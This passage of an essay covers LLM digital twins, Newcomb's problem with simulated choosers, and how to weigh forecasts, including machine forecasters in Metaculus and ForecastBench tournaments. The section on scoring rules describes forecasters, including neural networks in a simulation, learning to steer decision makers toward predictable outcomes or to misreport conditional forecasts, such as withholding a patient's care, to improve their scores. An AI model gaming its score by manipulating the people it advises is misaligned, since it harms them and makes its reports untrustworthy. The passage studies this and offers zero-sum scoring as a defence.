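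Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-examined twelve of the experiments in that dataset to test whether the simulations could identify who would respond more or less strongly than others in the same experimental condition. The median correlation was 0.028, which is close to useless. In one experiment, the simulations reproduced the average effect of rewording a question fairly well, but the correlation for individual differences was only 0.003.

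*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also found that simulations given personal information captured individuals only slightly better than simulations without it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, although GPT-4 did better on some traits. So someone who learns that "a simulation of you" made a forecast should ask how much more accurate it is than guessing the most common answer.

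A predictor's accuracy could exceed the retest figures. If people change a fifth of their answers within two weeks, a simulator working from an old interview will probably miss many of those changes, but a predictor that scanned your brain just before you chose might detect whatever had changed your mind.

### What a near-perfect record implies about the method

Neal argues that a predictor could be right about 99.99% of people only by simulating their thoughts. Sorting people into ever narrower groups eventually fails, because no past chooser shares all the details of your brain. To use those details, the predictor has to understand how a brain works and simulate yours, along with the room you are sitting in.

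Aaronson makes a similar argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. His chooser remembers an irritating counsellor from summer camp, counts the letters in three phrases from the memory, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. The predictor must foresee the memory to foresee that choice. Since you could base your choice on almost anything about yourself, Aaronson calls the problem of predicting it "you-complete", meaning that whoever can solve it can predict everything else about you too.

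A commenter objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, and that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether you accepted it. This is a good objection, because few people choose by counting letters. Suppose a share d of people choose in an arbitrary way that only a simulation could foresee, and everyone else's choice is obvious from their opinions. A predictor that only asks for opinions will then predict a fraction 1 − d/2 of people correctly. If one person in 500 chooses arbitrarily, its accuracy is 99.9%. To reach Neal's 99.99%, no more than one person in 5,000 could choose that way.

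How strongly a track record supports simulation depends on what else could have produced it. A run of 1,000 successes is about 21,000 times as likely from a simulator that is right 99.99% of the time as from an opinion-reader that is right 99% of the time. If the opinion-reader is right 99.9% of the time, the ratio is only about 2.5. Twenty successes with people who chose by counting letters would be far more informative, because a predictor that couldn't foresee the count would get all twenty right only about once in a million attempts.

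Even those twenty successes wouldn't rule out a stage magician who changes the contents of the box after you choose. Another of Aaronson's commenters thought this was a simpler explanation than a perfect copy of your mind. Such a trick would give a follower of CDT an ordinary reason to take one box, because her choice would affect the contents. She should take one box if her credence in the trick is above one in a thousand. Newcomb's problem stipulates that there are no tricks, but someone who met such a predictor in real life would have to rule them out herself, for example by having a friend guard the box.

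No one knows whether a human being could be simulated this closely. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown physical state, though thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain. Neal suspects that a close simulation is possible in principle but would still mispredict some people. A computer program choosing in artificial surroundings is much easier to copy, and a prediction of its choice could be perfect.

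A mediocre record doesn't rule out simulation either. A predictor could simulate people almost perfectly but have a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong boxes.

### When you may be the simulation

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of you would then be conscious, and its thoughts in front of the boxes would feel just like yours, so while deliberating you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are simulated, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. Neal finds it strange that David Lewis described prediction by replica in 1979 without mentioning this.

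Let s be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose you want the real person to have as much money as possible. If you are real, taking one box instead of two loses her $1,000. If you are simulated, it gains her $1,000,000. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive when s is above 1/1001. Neal sets s at one half, and the gain is then $499,500. EDT also recommends one box.

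With a prize only ten times the sure amount, the threshold would be 1/11.

The predictor's record, which earlier made no difference to a follower of CDT, now matters to her as evidence of how the predictor works. Neal considers only choosers who know that the predictor simulates them, but the calculation extends to those who merely suspect it. If you divide your credence equally between being the real chooser and being the simulated one whenever there is a simulation, CDT favors one-boxing once you think a simulation is more than about 0.2% likely. You might not think it even that likely if the predictor is a statistician with a questionnaire, but you easily could if it is an alien with a thousand straight successes.

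Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT, since both theories recommend one box here. This is convincing if near-perfect prediction requires simulation. But if an opinion-reader could be right 99.9% of the time, people who would take one box against it need another justification.

### How to assign the credence

Choosing a value for s is harder when the predictor simulates only some people. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The predictor is right half the time on heads and always on tails, so its accuracy is 75%.

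"Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it equally between the real you and the simulated you, so s is 1/4. "Thirding" gives equal probability to each chooser you might be. There is one on heads and two on tails, so s is 1/3. CDT recommends taking one box with either value of s.

The same model works for any accuracy R above one half if the predictor simulates you with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. Under thirding, s is (2R − 1)/2R, which is above 1/1001 exactly when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT's. Under halfing, the threshold for R is about 0.501. So a follower of CDT who thinks this way will agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem at almost every accuracy.

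Cooper and colleagues prove a more general version of this for thirding. If the prediction varies smoothly with your probability of choosing each act, CDT always permits the policy that would have been best in advance. If the prediction jumps, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning these credences guarantees that CDT permits that policy.

They also suggest that you might identify with a prediction even if the predictor didn't literally simulate you, because anything that behaves exactly as you do may count as a copy of you. That is hard to accept when the predictor just looks up your age group in a table. A percentage in a table doesn't see any boxes, so if you see them, you can't doubt that you are something other than that percentage.

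Neal ignores the possibility that there is no real chooser and no money, because in that case nothing you do affects anyone's winnings. You need only compare the chance that you are real with the chance that you are a simulation whose choice determines what goes in a real box.

### Consciousness and selfishness

The argument fails if simulations aren't conscious. You would then know that you were real, because you are conscious, and Neal thinks you should treat the predictor like one that sorts people into groups, which under CDT means taking both boxes. But an accurate simulation of you would reason the same way, claim to be conscious, and take both boxes too, so the real you would find the opaque box empty, as two-boxers usually do.

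It also fails if you are completely selfish. A simulated chooser will presumably stop existing soon after she decides, and she will never spend the million. If you are the simulation, then, your choice makes no difference to you, so you may as well assume that you are real. Under CDT you then take both boxes.

Neal replies that indifference to the real person would be bizarre, because her thoughts are almost the same as yours and you can never be sure you aren't her. He adds that you change from minute to minute, so if you cared only about yourself as you are now, you wouldn't care about your future either. A selfish chooser could answer that her future self will develop out of her present self, whereas the real person won't develop out of the simulation. That distinction seems coherent, even if few people would act on it.

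CDT recommends taking one box even if you care very little about the real person. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, you only need to value a dollar for the real person more than a tenth of a cent for yourself. You probably care that much about a stranger.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't measure your brain exactly could run several simulations with some random variation between them and predict the choice that most of them make. If each of three simulations independently had a 90% chance of matching your choice, the majority would match it 97.2% of the time.

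Neal works out what you should do if you know that the predictor uses three simulations and you can randomise. Suppose the real you and each simulated you independently take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real person's average winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which makes p about 0.99983. You should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

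Randomising helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. If you rarely take both boxes, two of your simulations will hardly ever both do so, so you sometimes collect the extra $1,000 at almost no risk to the million. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents. If the prize were only twice the sure amount, the best rate of taking both boxes would be about 9%, and the gain would be about 2%.

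This also makes sense from the inside. You have a 1/4 chance of being the real chooser, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. You have a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but then your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

It is zero at the same value of p. If you were certain that every version of you would take one box, your own vote would never be decisive, so you would want to take both. If the others took both boxes slightly too often, you would want to take one. EDT and CDT agree on this, given that your evidence about the other versions comes from the probability you choose and not from the result of the random draw.

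According to Neal, the result refutes the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must make the same choice. Randomising helps only because you and your simulations can make different choices.

### Reports inside a simulation

To find out how you would respond to a report, a predictor that simulates you has to show the simulated you that report. It hasn't made its prediction yet, so a report that reads "I predicted that you would take one box" is false. The predictor may never have lied to a real person, but that doesn't assure you that your report is true if you might be the simulated one.

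Suppose the predictor in the café simulates every customer twice, once hearing "tea" and once hearing "coffee", and then tells the real customer whichever drink she would order after hearing it named. A woman who always has tea hears "tea" in one simulation, "coffee" in the other, and "tea" in reality. The predictor has a perfect record with real customers like her, but one in three of the announcements that they and their simulations hear is wrong. If she hears "coffee" and is sure that the predictor works this way, she should conclude that she is in a simulation.

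Transparent boxes raise the same problem, because the million you see may be part of a simulated test. The predictor must choose what to show you in its simulations, and that choice affects who finds the real box full. In the table, a predictor that runs one simulation fills the box if the simulated person takes only one box. A predictor that runs two simulations fills it if both simulated people take one box and leaves it empty if both take two boxes.

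| What you would do | Test with a full box | Test with an empty box | One test of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever you see | Full | Full | Full |
| Both boxes whatever you see | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| One box if full, both if empty | Full | Empty | Needs a default |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Empty | Full | Needs a default |

The predictor could also save time by stopping as soon as the simulated choice fits the contents, that is, one box when it is full or both when it is empty. Someone who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty would then get whichever contents the predictor tested first. The choices of someone with the opposite policy never fit, so the predictor would still need a default for her.

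The full-box test matches the rule in Arbital's version of the problem. If you see an empty box, you must be real, so under CDT you should take both boxes. If you see a full one, you may be simulated. Suppose you expect to take both boxes. The real you will then almost certainly find the opaque box empty, so you are almost certainly simulated and should take only the full box. If you expect to take one box, you are equally likely to be real or simulated, and taking one is still better. CDT therefore leads to the same policy as FDT, which is to take only the opaque box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

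The empty-box test reverses these conclusions. The simulation never sees the million, so if you see it, you must be real and should take both boxes. If the box is empty, you may be in the test and should take only that box. With one test of each kind, two of your three possible situations are simulated, and neither a full nor an empty box proves that you are real. You therefore need to know what the predictor shows people in its tests, which you can't learn from a list of its forecasts and people's real choices.

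She may have reason to leave the thousand even if she is fairly sure that the money is real. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor ran a conscious full-box test, and she expects to take one box. When she sees the million, her credence that she is in the test should be about 0.5% under halfing and 1% under thirding, both above the 1/1001 threshold for leaving the thousand.

The possibility that you are being simulated, which *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* relied on, gives less support to taking Left in Bomb. If you expect to take Left, a bomb you see is almost certainly simulated, and taking Left will save the real person $100. If you expect to take Right, the bomb is as likely to be real as simulated, and saving $100 isn't worth an even chance of burning to death. CDT therefore supports whichever choice you already expected to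 make. If the predictor studied your brain without running a conscious simulation, you know that the bomb is real, and under CDT you should pay the $100.

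## Weighing a forecaster's reports about the world

Most forecasts people hear are about events such as storms, elections or interest rates. These forecasts are usually simpler to weigh than a forecast of what you will choose, because you have little influence on the event and nobody has set your payoff by predicting what you will do. You still have to decide how confident to be after hearing the forecast, and what to do if you know something the forecaster doesn't.

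### Deferring to an expert

Haim Gaifman set out the basic principle in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1988). You treat someone as an expert on an event if, on learning that her probability for it is x, you make yours x too:

Pr(event | the expert's probability is x) = x.

Adopting a forecaster's probability as your own assumes that you have no relevant information she lacks. If she gives a 70% chance that a bridge will reopen by June, and you have just seen it collapse, you should be less than 70% confident that it will.

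How you should use extra information depends on why you defer to the forecaster. Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes a "database expert", who has more evidence than you, from an "analyst expert", who is better at judging what evidence supports. A clerk who has read all the contractor's reports is a database expert on the bridge. If you learn something the clerk hasn't heard, you may be able to work out what it implies as well as the clerk could. A retired engineer who has read only what you have read is an analyst expert, so you should give her your news and ask for her probability again. If you can't ask, Adam Elga advises in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that you believe what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence.

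### Why calibration is a weak credential

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. Calibration is surprisingly easy to achieve, and is the equivalent for probabilities of accuracy given the prediction.

In the earlier radio example, it rained on 36 mornings out of 100. Someone who said "36%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would tell you nothing if you already knew how often it rains. The radio would also be calibrated if it said "75%" on the 40 mornings when it forecast rain and "10%" on the other 60, and you could use those forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

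The Brier score distinguishes these forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The last column of the table gives 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), the scale used by ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting.

| What the forecaster says | Brier score | ForecastBench scale |
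|---|---|---|
| 50% every morning | 0.250 | 50 |
| 36% every morning | 0.230 | 52 |
| 100% on the 40 mornings, 0% on the other 60 | 0.160 | 60 |
| 75% on the 40 mornings, 10% on the other 60 | 0.129 | 64 |
| 100% whenever it rains, 0% whenever it doesn't | 0 | 100 |

The forecaster in the third row is badly overconfident but still scores better than the calibrated one who always says 36%. If you have her record, you can also correct her overconfidence by treating "100%" as 75% and "0%" as 10%. No correction could make the constant 36% forecast informative, because it is the same every morning. So when you defer to a forecaster's figure, the probability you adopt should be how often events have happened when she gave that figure.

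Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, typically score 68.9 on ForecastBench, while ordinary people average 62.8. Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened would also score 68.9. Harford calls this score much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience.

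A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. If it rained on only one morning in a hundred, a forecaster who always said 1% would score 90. It is best to compare a forecaster with a simple method applied to the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses prediction markets on how much films would earn. Their forecasts were only 6% better, on a logarithmic scale, than those of a simple model based on the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it.

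Calibration can also vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Someone relying on a forecast in one of those areas should look at the record for that area alone.

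### Adding what the forecaster didn't know

Suppose you think the bridge has a 50% chance of reopening by June, and then a forecaster with a good record says 70%. A friend at the site tells you the steel has arrived, which the forecaster hasn't heard. You judge this news to be three times as likely if the bridge will reopen by June as if it won't.

The easiest way to combine the 70% probability with the news is to use odds. The probability is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3. The news multiplies these odds by 3, giving 21 to 3, or a probability of 87.5%.

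This calculation requires the news to be independent of the forecaster's evidence, meaning that her evidence wouldn't help you predict the news if you already knew whether the bridge would reopen on time. If she already knew about the steel, her 70% takes it into account and you should stay at 70%. If your news had two parts, one multiplying the odds by 1.5 and the other by 2, and she knew only the first, you should multiply by 2 alone, which gives odds of 14 to 3, or about 82%.

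The same problem arises with two forecasters who both say 70%. If each has separate evidence beyond what they share, the rule is

combined odds = (first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds) / odds on the shared evidence alone.

| What the two forecasters share | Your credence after hearing 70% from both |
|---|---|
| Only the even odds they started from | 84% |
| Also a report that multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 78% |
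| All their evidence | 70% |

A base rate that both forecasters start from is shared evidence. If 70% of such bridges reopen on time, and both forecasters started from that figure and found nothing to change it, your credence should be 70%. Multiplying their odds as if they had started from 50% would count the base rate twice.

You rarely know exactly which evidence forecasters share, and most of them read the same news. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, therefore combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median. This wastes some information, since the median of two 70% forecasts is 70% even when they rest on separate evidence, but it avoids counting the same newspaper article more than once.

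In a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting programs, or "bots", the best single bot scored −4.51 against a team of human professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy. The median forecasts of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, but those of much larger groups did worse because the groups included weaker bots.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, announcing a forecast has had no effect on the event. Now suppose a council announces the probability of a traffic jam on the coast road this Saturday. Without an announcement, the probability would be 0.8. More drivers stay at home when the council announces a higher probability, so announcing x makes the probability of a jam 0.8 − 0.5x.

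If the council announces 80%, the probability falls to 40%. If it announces 40%, more people drive and the probability is 60%. An announced probability x matches the resulting probability only if x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so x = 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

Two papers from 1954 showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls, where publishing a candidate's expected vote share might move voters toward the likely winner or the likely loser. Simon proved that if the actual share varies continuously with the published one, there is some figure a pollster can publish that will turn out to be correct.

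Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar result in *The Predictability of Social Events*. If farmers hear that the price of a crop will be high, they plant more and the price falls. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that someone who can predict the price privately and knows how farmers will react can generally make a correct public prediction, provided that the price stays within finite limits and the reaction is continuous.

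When a forecaster announces a single probability, an announcement of 0% can't be higher than the probability it produces, and an announcement of 100% can't be lower. If the resulting probability never jumps as the announcement rises, the two must be equal for some announcement from 0% to 100%.

Knowing that an accurate forecast exists doesn't help a forecaster find it if she doesn't know how people will react. She might try announcing a forecast, seeing how often jams follow, and announcing that frequency next time. For the coast road, her forecasts would go from 80% to 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, and gradually settle at 53.3%. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees an accurate forecast if changing the forecast by n points changes behaviour by no more than n points. But to guarantee that repeated correction works, the change in behaviour must be smaller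 than n by some fixed proportion. For example, if announcing a forecast of x made the probability of a jam 1 − x, a forecaster who started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would have been correct.

If people's reactions change abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after people react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low because the patient doesn't get the care, and any higher forecast is too high because the patient does. A contrarian individual causes the same problem, but a crowd often reacts more smoothly because people change their plans at different forecast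 values.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the announced chance is 50% or less. Above 50%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99%. A forecaster would be right whether she announced 5% or 99%. The deference principle doesn't help her choose, because depositors who hear "99%" should believe it even though the announcement itself makes the bank likely to fail.

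In a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Abram Demski points out that a system that looks for self-consistent forecasts has to choose one, if only at random, and its choice can influence the world. He adds that this can happen without anyone intending it. If someone often asks a predictor what they will do and tends to follow the answer, they become more predictable, and the predictor learns to repeat the answers that work best as suggestions.

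### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence

How a forecaster chooses among these forecasts may depend on how she is scored. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting your actual credence is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper when the forecast has no effect on the event. But it gives better (lower) expected scores for more predictable events. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25 for an event she considers 50% likely and 0.09 for one she considers 90% likely. Hudson notes that all strictly proper rules favour extreme probabilities in this way, so a forecaster who can influence an event has an incentive to make it more predictable.

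In the bank example, an accurate forecast of 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and an accurate forecast of 99% has one of 0.0099. A forecaster who cared only about her score would forecast 99% and start the bank run, and her record would look excellent afterwards.

The best-scoring forecast may not be self-consistent. For the coast road, announcing 52.5% gives a slightly better expected score than announcing 53.3%, although the actual probability of a jam after announcing 52.5% is 53.75%. The gap between the forecast and the actual probability is much larger in intensive care, where the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. Without extra care, the patient has a 90% chance of dying, and 70% is the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering that care. It is therefore also one of the worst forecasts for the patient.

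The hospital can ask for conditional forecasts, meaning the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. This lets the hospital compare the two and removes the forecast's hidden effect on the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence which option the hospital chooses. If she honestly reports 20% with care and 90% without, the patient gets the care, and her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she falsely reports 95% with care, the hospital withholds it, and her expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody will find out that the 95% was false, because the patient never received the care.

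Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each gets her own accuracy score minus the other's. The hospital judges each option by the more optimistic forecast.

Suppose one forecaster falsely reports a 95% chance of a good outcome with care, while the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital believes the higher figure and gives the care, and the dishonest forecaster loses badly. If both say 95%, either could win by switching to 20%. If one overstates the chance of a good outcome without care, the hospital withholds care and the honest forecaster wins. When both are honest, they tie whatever the hospital does, so neither gains from getting it to choose the more predictable option.

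Hudson proves that when forecasters are scored in a certain kind of zero-sum competition and all know the true probabilities, the person who consults them can always identify the option she prefers. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the options she doesn't choose, although their forecasts for those options may still be inaccurate. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works.

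In a small simulation, neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a decision maker. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer her towards actions whose results were easy to predict. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and her results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training prevented this steering and also removed it from networks that had already learned it.

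The assumption that the forecasters have the same information is a serious limitation, since people often consult two forecasters because they know different things. Networks whose predictions differed slightly still behaved well, which is encouraging but far from a test in a real hospital. Zero-sum scoring also removes only the incentive that comes from the score, so a forecaster who owned shares in a rival bank would still profit from the run. Harford worries similarly about accurate forecasting systems controlled by very powerful companies, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's remark that you can be certain of someone's whereabouts tomorrow only by forcing them to be there.

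Even an honest conditional forecast may not answer the decision maker's question. In Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), someone in 2025 wants to know whether electing Democrats in 2026 would harm the economy, and asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if they win. The honest answer might be "very likely", simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and would probably continue. Treating that answer as a reason to vote against them would repeat the mistake of the son who avoided graduate school.

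One remedy is to include other facts in the condition, such as the state of the economy before the vote, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about, but a program could handle them. No one can rerun an election to check the answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

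### The public record of machine forecasters

Programs built around language models now compete with people in public forecasting tournaments. Many search the news, produce several forecasts and combine them into a probability. Their records show that even a simple comparison between forecasters takes a lot of work to establish.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) presents the results of the spring tournament in Metaculus's FutureEval series. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions between January and mid-April, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots to compare with the professionals based on the bots' scores on the other questions, so luck on the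 99 shared questions did not affect the selection.

Wilson (2026) adds the following season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and gives the scores since the series began. A score below zero means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
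| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The differences in the two 2026 seasons are too small to establish that the Pros are still better, but they don't establish that the two groups are equal either. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the shared questions that season, and the average was close only because many of the bots' wins were larger. In summer, individual Pros held the top four places.

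Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot came third in the spring 2026 contest, which had about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the company behind one of the entrants, but anyone could check the leaderboard. With so few questions, the order of the top forecasters is partly luck.

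Results on ForecastBench, which uses different questions, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions are generated from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and looking up base rates helps a great deal with these. The other half come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about unusual events. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too.

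The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the machines answered later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Hatch objects to the comparison for this reason in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Hatch runs Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus results are better evidence on this point because people and machines answered the same questions at the same time.

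These records mostly cover questions that get clear answers within weeks or months, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of forecast. Alexander reports that the machines did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts expect this to improve gradually. This matters if you want to use a machine as Hall's analyst expert, because "how likely is this, given my extra evidence?" is a conditional question.

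Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, leading human and machine forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year. One miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so anyone who hears their next AI forecast should probably adjust it upwards.

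Publishing the forecasts probably had little effect on most of the outcomes. A bot's tournament entry is unlikely to have changed the number of cars Tesla delivered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots only to stop the bots from copying them. Forecasts could more easily affect the outcomes of other questions. The spring Cup included a question about whether the United States would attack Iran, and a forecast of war from a source that both governments trusted might change what they did. Forecasts of share prices could affect the prices if enough traders followed them.

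The machines' track records therefore come mostly from events that their forecasts were unlikely to change. We can't tell from these records whether the machines would become more or less accurate if hospitals, banks and governments began to act on the forecasts. Accuracy could fall because people react to the forecasts, or rise because people do what the machines predict.
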